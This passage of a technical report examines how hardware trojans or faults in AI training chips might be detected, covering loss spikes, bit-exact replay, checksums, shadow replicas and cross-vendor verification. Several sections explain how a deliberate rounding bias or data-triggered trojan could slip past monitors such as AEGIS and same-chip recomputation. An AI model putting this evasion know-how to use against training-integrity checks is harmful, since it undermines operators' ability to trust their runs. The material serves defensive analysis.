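Google restarted PaLM's training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. *COPUS* reports that PaLM had roughly 20 spikes and that Meta lowered the learning rate before restarting its OPT model.

Later teams often leave short spikes alone. *K2-V2* (2025) reports rolling back only for wide spikes that threatened the run. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes software that skips the update when it detects a spike and mixes that batch's data into later batches.

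Restarting from a checkpoint does not always work. Near step 199,555 of one phase of *K2-Horizon*'s largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Six attempts to resume from step 199,500 reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps of it. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared about 1,000 steps later. The run then resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back to an earlier one worked. *K2-Horizon* describes how the run got past these spikes but doesn't identify what caused them.

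DeepSeek had similar trouble with the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks restored the run temporarily, but the spikes came back. They consistently accompanied extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse. DeepSeek capped some activations and, after a spike, temporarily used slightly older weights to assign tokens. Both measures worked, but DeepSeek says the reason is still an open question.

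Other large runs have been much smoother. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a single spike in pre-training on about 17.6 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports none for three models, the largest of which has 400 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens. These counts depend on the definition of a spike. *K2-Horizon* describes four of its six runs as stable, yet each had between 33 and 226 spikes by the paper's sensitive measure.

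### The base-rate problem

Loss spikes are so common in runs without a trojan that a single spike is very weak evidence of one. Suppose one run in 1,000 uses chips with a trojan that always causes a spike. If 95% of clean runs also have spikes, seeing one raises the probability of a trojan from 0.1% to only 0.105%.

Counting spikes doesn't help much to detect a trojan either. *K2-Horizon*'s 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on the same batches in the same order, but the 7-billion model had 509 spikes and the 32-billion model had 105. A few dozen extra spikes from a trojan would not stand out against that much variation.

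The usual repairs make diagnosis harder because they work whether or not anyone knows the cause. Lowering the learning rate, skipping a batch or capping activations could hide a hardware fault, just as stabilising the queries and keys can. Some of the evidence is also soon lost. *K2-Horizon*'s developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps for the long term.

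An unexplained spike is stronger evidence of a trojan when training is usually smooth. If only 5% of clean runs had spikes, seeing one would raise the probability of a trojan from 0.1% to about 2%. An innocent cause would still be far more likely, but the spike might justify checking the hardware.

Smoother training does not help against a trojan that makes a model slightly worse without causing a spike. The automatic monitor for *K2-Horizon*'s largest run rolled training back only if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. Late in the first phase the loss averaged 0.88, so a trojan that raised it to 0.89 would not have triggered a rollback.

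## Telling deliberate bias from ordinary failure

An operator with a suspicious training run needs to know whether the arithmetic was wrong, whether the hardware caused the error, and whether someone intended it. Replaying parts of the run can show that a result was wrong, and often which chip produced it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, because an accidental design flaw and a trojan can produce the same wrong numbers.

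### Making a run repeatable

The basic tool is bit-exact replay, which repeats a computation under fixed conditions and checks that every output bit matches. It works only if the software is deterministic, and training software usually isn't. Results can change with the network layout and number of GPUs. Zheng and colleagues point out that some GPU operations also add numbers in whatever order the chip's threads finish.

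ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the routines and the order of communication throughout its production runs as well as during replays. Training still uses random choices, such as the order of the data, but the software can regenerate them. Although engineers had to rewrite some routines, the time per step changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%.

Near-agreement between two runs does not rule out a rounding bias. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often treat two results as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance. A tolerance loose enough to prevent false alarms also hides small, systematic drifts, which is what a rounding bias would cause. The paper's tool instead finds the first operation at which two runs differ by even one bit.

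In one reported run on a thousand GPUs, the gradient norm looked wrong after more than 3,000 steps. Experts searched for the cause for five days without finding it. It was a software bug that corrupted a few rows of one gradient when rare combinations of tokens appeared. The loss had first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by only 0.00001. Finding the first mismatch matters because the weights drift apart after any error, so it is hard to tell from the finished models where the error began.

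### What each replay shows

An operator who has saved the inputs of a suspicious step and a hash of its outputs (a short code that changes if any bit does) can replay the step. The replay can run on the same chip, on another chip of the same design, on a different design, or in software that imitates the chip bit for bit. The table shows whether the replay should match the saved hash. This assumes that the software is deterministic and that the different design can follow the same arithmetic rules.

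| Cause of the failure | Same chip | Another chip of the same design | Different design | Bit-accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical instability in the software | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Transient fault | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Defective chip | Either | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Trojan in one chip | Match if the trigger recurs | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
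| Trojan in every chip | Match if the trigger recurs | Match if the trigger recurs | Mismatch | Mismatch, unless researchers built the model from affected chips |

When numerical instability causes a failure, the results match on every chip, because each chip followed the arithmetic rules and the rules caused the problem, as in the GPT-2 failure. A bit-accurate model can show whether a chip rounded correctly, whereas replaying the computation in higher precision shows only how much harm the rounding did.

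A mismatch can also come from a software bug. Some bugs depend on the timing of threads, so they come and go on healthy chips much like a transient fault. Lei and colleagues describe an alarm that looked like corrupted hardware but came from software that had written outside its part of the memory. The operator can distinguish a bug from a hardware defect by moving the work to other chips, since a bug can appear on any of them but a defect stays with its chip.

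Zheng and colleagues started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked in at least four of the others, at different steps. The engineers took this as a sign of faulty hardware, since a coding error would normally make the runs fail at the same point, and tests on the suspect machines confirmed a defective GPU. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) also reports loss spikes that engineers traced to a single faulty GPU.

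One clean replay is weak evidence that a chip works correctly. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They then repeated the faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and estimated an error rate of about two in a billion. When the correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

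Other defects produce the same error every time a computation is repeated. *LLM-PRISM* notes that a stuck-at fault has the same effect under all operating conditions, while a fault caused by slow circuits may appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds. A stuck wire and a trojan in one chip therefore look the same in the table.

Replay can sometimes narrow a fault to a small part of a chip. In another case, Lei and colleagues found wrong numbers at regular intervals in a 768 by 2,048 matrix and traced them to one of the GPU's execution units. The unit's matrix circuit gave wrong answers for the same inputs that its ordinary arithmetic circuit computed correctly.

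### How many samples a test needs

If a chip rounds stochastically and keeps no record of its random bits, the operator has to measure many errors against a trusted reference and check whether they average to zero.

If the errors have a spread (standard deviation) of s, the average of n errors has a spread of s/√n. A bias b stands out clearly once it is five times that spread, which requires

n = (5s/b)²

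When stochastic rounding is applied to a number that lies a fraction δ of a ULP above its lower neighbour, the variance of the error is δ(1 − δ). This averages 1/6 over all values of δ, so the standard deviation s is about 0.41 ULP. The operator needs about 4,300 samples to detect a bias of 1/32 ULP, the size that made nanoGPT diverge.

A trojan that acts only occasionally is much harder to detect this way. If it biases one operation in a million, the average bias is a million times smaller, and the number of samples needed rises by a factor of a million squared, to about 4 × 10¹⁵. At a billion comparisons per second, that would take around 50 days.

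Bit-exact comparison needs far fewer samples because a healthy chip never produces a mismatch, so a single mismatch is enough. If one result in a million is wrong, about 3 million random samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one. An average bias of 1/32 ULP in those one-in-a-million results is somewhat harder to catch, because each wrong rounding moves a result by a whole ULP and only about one in 32 of them needs to be wrong. The comparison then needs about 96 million samples, which still takes only a tenth of a second at the same speed.

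These figures assume that the test inputs activate the trojan as often as training does. Suppose the trigger is one particular combination of four BF16 numbers, or 64 bits. Random inputs would match it about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries. At a billion tries per second, a test would need about 1,750 years to have a 95% chance of activating the trojan even once. Neither method can detect an error that never occurs during the test. An attacker who could get the right numbers into the training data could still activate the trojan at will.

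Tests with artificial inputs often miss even accidental faults. When Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs of one faulty multiplication, errors appeared only within certain ranges. The manufacturer's diagnostics caught two of eight faulty machines, but these were unusually hard cases because all eight had passed screening before entering the cluster. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, standard hardware tests caught 30% of the defective GPUs, and a widely used stress test caught 20%.

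Recording the training run itself lets the operator detect a trojan without knowing its trigger or setting it off again. If the trojan acted in a recorded step, the record contains the wrong outputs, and replaying that step on trusted hardware will produce different ones. The amount of replay needed depends on how many steps the trojan affected. The table assumes a run of 100,000 steps, from which the operator picks steps to replay at random.

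| Steps in which the trojan acted | Steps to replay for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 250 | about 1,200 |
| 5 | about 45,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

A trojan that slowly biased a run would have to act often, so replaying well under 1% of the steps would probably expose it. A trojan that needed only a few precisely chosen errors could go undetected unless nearly every step was replayed, although errors that precise would be extremely hard for a circuit to produce.

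Recording also slows training. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, computing hashes only where GPUs exchange data slowed it by 4.3%, while computing them after every operation slowed it by 684%. Hashing only at exchanges is usually enough to show that something went wrong. It misses an error that later rounding erases before the next exchange, but that exchange doesn't carry the error to the rest of the model either.

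### Recomputing on the same chip

Engineers have built several systems to catch accidental hardware errors during training, and these systems might also catch a trojan. Many of them run the same computation twice and compare the results.

Xia and colleagues' TrainSDC system computes attention's queries and keys twice and compares short codes calculated from the bits of each result. This check and the system's other protections together slow training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

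*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) goes further and executes every operation twice. Large runs often discard activations to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass, which means much of the forward pass already runs twice. *SpareTrain* uses this repetition as a check and runs the other repeated work when the GPU would otherwise be idle. This slowed training by 3% to 14% on up to 32 GPUs.

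If both computations run on the same chip, a trojan that makes the same error each time will pass both checks. A trojan whose trigger counts operations might act on only one computation, which would expose it. But the attacker could avoid this by making the trigger depend on the data, which is the same both times.

The second computation would be more useful on a different kind of chip, or at least in a different circuit on the same chip. For example, Lei and colleagues found an execution unit whose matrix circuit was faulty but whose ordinary circuit worked correctly. However, healthy circuits of different kinds also round differently, so the operator would need to know how large a difference to expect.

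### Why checksums miss small errors

Checksums verify a matrix product without repeating it. If C = AB and w is a column of ones, then Cw contains the sum of each row of C. Calculating A(Bw) gives the same sums with much less work than the full product. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of C are (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these also gives 41 and 93. If a fault changed the 22 to 23, the first row of C would sum to 42, which would not match the 41 from A(Bw).

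On a real chip the two sums differ slightly because of rounding, so the check needs a threshold. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* used

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

Here k is the number of products in each sum, u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, and ‖A‖ is the largest row sum of A after removing the minus signs.

Ma and colleagues added this check to every linear layer of an eight-layer model and trained it in FP32 on their defective nodes. It raised frequent alarms on node 14 and few or none on the others. They suggest three reasons:

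- The errors were too rare or too small to exceed the threshold. Even if all the wrong attention outputs on node 10 had fallen in one row, they would have changed its sum by a factor of only about five, which was unlikely to set off the alarm.
- The extra work made the accelerators less busy, which may have made the faults rarer.
- The faults may have been outside the matrix multiplications, where the check could not see them.

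The check was unusable in BF16 because it raised false alarms on healthy nodes. The theory behind its threshold requires k × u to be below 0.01, where k is the number of products summed and u is the format's machine epsilon. With 4,096 products, k × u is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16.

Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, solves much of this problem by calculating the checksum from the matrix unit's FP32 sums, before the chip rounds them to BF16. In tests with injected errors, it reliably detected errors about 10,000 times smaller than those a checksum calculated from the BF16 results could detect.

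AEGIS also uses the fact that each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the total gradient must stay the same when the backward pass distributes it according to these weights. Suppose two tokens have output gradients of 4 and 8. The first attends only to itself, and the second gives weights of 0.25 to the first token and 0.75 to itself. The gradients of their values are then 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 and 0.75 × 8 = 6, which add up to 12, as the output gradients do. If a fault changed the 0.25 to 0.5, the value gradients would add up to 14.

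Such checks have an advantage over recomputation in catching a trojan because they compare two different calculations, so a chip that repeated the same error could still fail them. But AEGIS would lose this advantage at its next stage. When a checksum of a matrix product looks suspicious, the system repeats that calculation and reports a fault only if the bits differ. As described, the repeat seems to run on the same GPU. If the trojan made the same error again, the results would match, and AEGIS would treat the alarm as rounding noise.

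A deliberate bias could also stay within the detection thresholds. AEGIS sets its threshold from recent checksum differences and raises it after each alarm, so a skew present from the start would be included in that baseline. Ma and colleagues' threshold comes from a worst-case limit that allows for every rounding error going in the same direction, so a circuit that always rounded up would probably stay below it.

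In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. It detected 18 incidents, 12 by comparing repeated computations and six through checksums and related warnings. A trojan that produces the same error each time a computation is repeated would defeat the comparison method, which found most of the accidental faults.

### Comparing chips of the same design

Comparing chips can expose a trojan in one of them. Zheng and colleagues' SDCHunter divides a cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. Any difference between their hashes reveals a fault. If it is unclear which half is right, the system compares them with a third set of machines. This first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and the run can then continue without the suspect machines. A second stage compares results layer by layer to find the defective GPU. A trojan in a single chip would show up just as a defect would, provided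 it acted during the replay.

By publication, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report that it caught all the confirmed cases, but a fault shared by every GPU would never have been confirmed. They acknowledge that the method fails if every group is wrong in the same way, in which case they would use machines known to be good and the manufacturer's diagnostics. Neither is reliable against a trojan in every chip, because the good machines would have the same trojan if they used the same design, and the manufacturer might be the attacker.

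Some systems compare chips more loosely. TrainSDC measures how much each layer increases the size of the activations on one worker and compares this with the median of the other workers. AEGIS warns the operator when a checksum difference on one GPU is, for example, a million times larger than normal for the group. These comparisons suit large accidental errors, but a slight rounding bias would not stand out even if it affected only one chip.

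Comparing only the weights across copies of a model is weaker still. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that an error in the forward or backward pass spreads to every copy when the chips combine their gradients. All the copies then apply the same wrong update, so their weights match.

Ma and colleagues propose a shadow replica to catch errors before this happens. This is one additional copy of the model, running on its own machines. At each step it repeats the work of one of the regular copies on the same training examples and compares the gradients. They note that Google used a similar idea for Gemini, with spare machines that scanned for corruption.

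One shadow can check all the copies, so with 128 regular copies it would add less than 1% to the hardware. If it checked one randomly chosen copy at each step, and one copy had a trojan that acted at every step, it would have a 95% chance of catching the trojan within about 380 steps. If the trojan acted in only 1% of steps, this would take about 38,000 steps.

These numbers hold only if the shadow's own chips are sound. If they came from the same product line and every chip had the trojan, the gradients would always match. A shadow built from another company's chips could catch the trojan, but only if sound chips of the two designs gave matching results.

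### Checking across different hardware

The matrix units in different chip designs follow different rules for adding and rounding, so it is difficult to make their results agree. An operator should therefore expect a small difference between an NVIDIA chip and an AMD chip.

Research on verifiable training deals with the same problem for a different reason. A customer who pays another company to train a model may want proof that the company did the work correctly. The most direct way to prove this is to have an auditor repeat the training, but the auditor may have different GPUs.

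*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer and the auditor both compute in higher precision than they need and round the intermediate results. The rounding erases most of the tiny differences between GPUs. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that the two GPUs might round it differently, the trainer records which way it was rounded and the auditor copies that choice. The method exactly reproduced the training of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

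Under this scheme, a trojan in the trainer's chips could go unnoticed only by affecting numbers near a boundary. It could still push all of those numbers in the same direction, and the auditor would copy every choice. The auditor could check for this by counting whether the recorded choices went up about as often as down.

*Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) sends the same job to several companies. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and works out which company is right. To make honest results match, its software fixes the order of floating-point operations on all hardware. The customer gets the right answer if at least one company is honest. But if every chip in a product line had a trojan, an honest company using those chips would return the wrong answer without knowing it, so at least one honest company would need unaffected hardware.

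Zhou and colleagues show that runs can agree exactly more often than engineers tend to expect. They matched runs that used different versions of the code and even different training frameworks. Teams at ByteDance also use the tool to check for errors when they move work between GPUs and other kinds of accelerators.

Making a computation deterministic on one chip design adds almost no computing time, but getting identical results from two different designs can add a lot. Software can choose which products go into a matrix unit and when, but the circuit determines how the unit adds each batch. To match another design exactly, the auditor may have to avoid the matrix units, which provide most of the chip's speed, or imitate one chip's arithmetic in software on the other.

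Reproducing an entire training run in software would be far too slow, but the operator can check a sample. Checking the 96 million results from the earlier calculation, each the sum of 8,192 products, takes about 8 × 10¹¹ multiplications. This is tiny next to a large training run, even if the software is thousands of times slower than the chip. The operator would have to save the inputs of randomly chosen operations during training, and would need a model of the chip's arithmetic based on the published design or on chips known to be clean.

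Chips with different designs can come from the same manufacturer. TSMC, for example, makes chips for both NVIDIA and AMD. A saboteur there could in principle alter both, but to avoid a mismatch they would have to make two different circuits produce the same wrong bits, which would be much harder than altering one.

### From a wrong result to an intention

Once a replay has confirmed a hardware error, the operator can repair the run without knowing whether the error was deliberate, by replacing the chips and going back to a checkpoint from before the damage. Intent matters for later decisions, such as whether to trust the supplier's other products.

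Changes in a bad chip's error rate give some clues about whether the fault is deliberate. Zheng and colleagues found that the error rate of a defective GPU usually rises over time, which the manufacturer attributed to gradual changes in electrical resistance. Faults caused by slow circuits also depend on voltage and clock speed, so an operator could vary these and see whether the error rate changes. A change suggests a worn or marginal circuit, although the wear could be deliberate, as in Heidary and Joardar's attack. If the error rate stays the same, the cause could be a stuck wire, a design flaw or a trojan.

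Intermittent errors are also ambiguous. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it passed every test, but the same fault returned a month later. A trojan that counted operations and reset its counter on restart would behave in much the same way.

If every chip in a product line makes the same error, random damage is not a plausible explanation, because independent defects would not produce identical wrong bits. The error could still come from an honest design mistake. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a few entries had been mistakenly left out of a lookup table. Intel estimated that this affected one in nine billion random divisions, so a tester would have needed to try about 27 billion for a 95% chance of finding one. The flaw was rare, depended on the data, affected every early Pentium and had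 passed Intel's tests, so from outside it might have looked the same as a trojan.

Design flaws that affect chip arithmetic are well documented, while arithmetic trojans in training chips are not, so a flaw is the more likely explanation unless there is evidence of a trojan. Some apparent flaws are ordinary design choices, such as the downward rounding in AMD's MI300 chips.

An investigator can look for evidence of tampering in the circuit by removing the chip's layers one at a time, photographing them and comparing the circuit with the design files. If the silicon contains circuitry that the files do not, someone probably changed the design after it left the designer, either at the factory or on the way there. If the two match, the error was already in the files and may have come from the designer, the supplier of a ready-made block or the software that generated the circuit.

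A circuit's function is better evidence of intent than its location. A circuit that changes the rounding only after a certain number of operations, or only when a particular pattern appears, has no obvious engineering purpose. The activation conditions in fast16 were revealing for the same reason. A trojan without a trigger would leave much weaker evidence, because a rounding circuit with too few random bits looks like an attempt to save space, and swapped wires on an adder look like an arbitrary layout choice.

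In such cases the investigator would have to rely on evidence from the supply chain. Design records could show who requested a change, when, and what reason they gave. The investigator could also buy the same model of chip anonymously through another channel. If only one customer's chips gave wrong results, someone might have tampered with them on the way, although a bad production batch could also explain it. If all the chips gave wrong results, the investigator would still need records or witnesses to tell a mistake from a plan, and the company holding those records might itself be under suspicion.
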